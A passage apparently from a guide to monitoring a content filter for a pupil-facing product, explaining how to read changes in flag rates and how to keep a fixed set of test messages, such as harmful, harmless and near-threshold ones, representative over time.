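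| Harmful test messages caught | Harmless test messages flagged | Likely reason for fewer flags |
|---|---|---|
| As many as before | Fewer | The filter makes fewer mistakes |
| Fewer | As many or fewer | The filter has become less sensitive |
| As many as before | As many as before | The traffic has changed, or some of it no longer reaches the filter |

Because the messages stay the same, the team can compare verdicts one by one. Suppose the filter caught 180 of 200 harmful messages in January and 160 in February, missing 25 it had caught before and catching five it had missed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a loss this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. The team should also store the severity ratings, since a message's rating can drop from "high" to "medium" without changing whether the filter blocks it.

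The set has to resemble the product's traffic. A set written in English might have missed a change that affected only Korean. The set also needs messages close to the filter's threshold. These would make poor canaries because a working filter sometimes misses them, but their results are the first to change when the filter's sensitivity changes. Over time, pupils will find new slang and new ways to hide a request, and an old set will stop representing them. The team can then add a second set and keep running the first, so that results can still be compared with earlier months.
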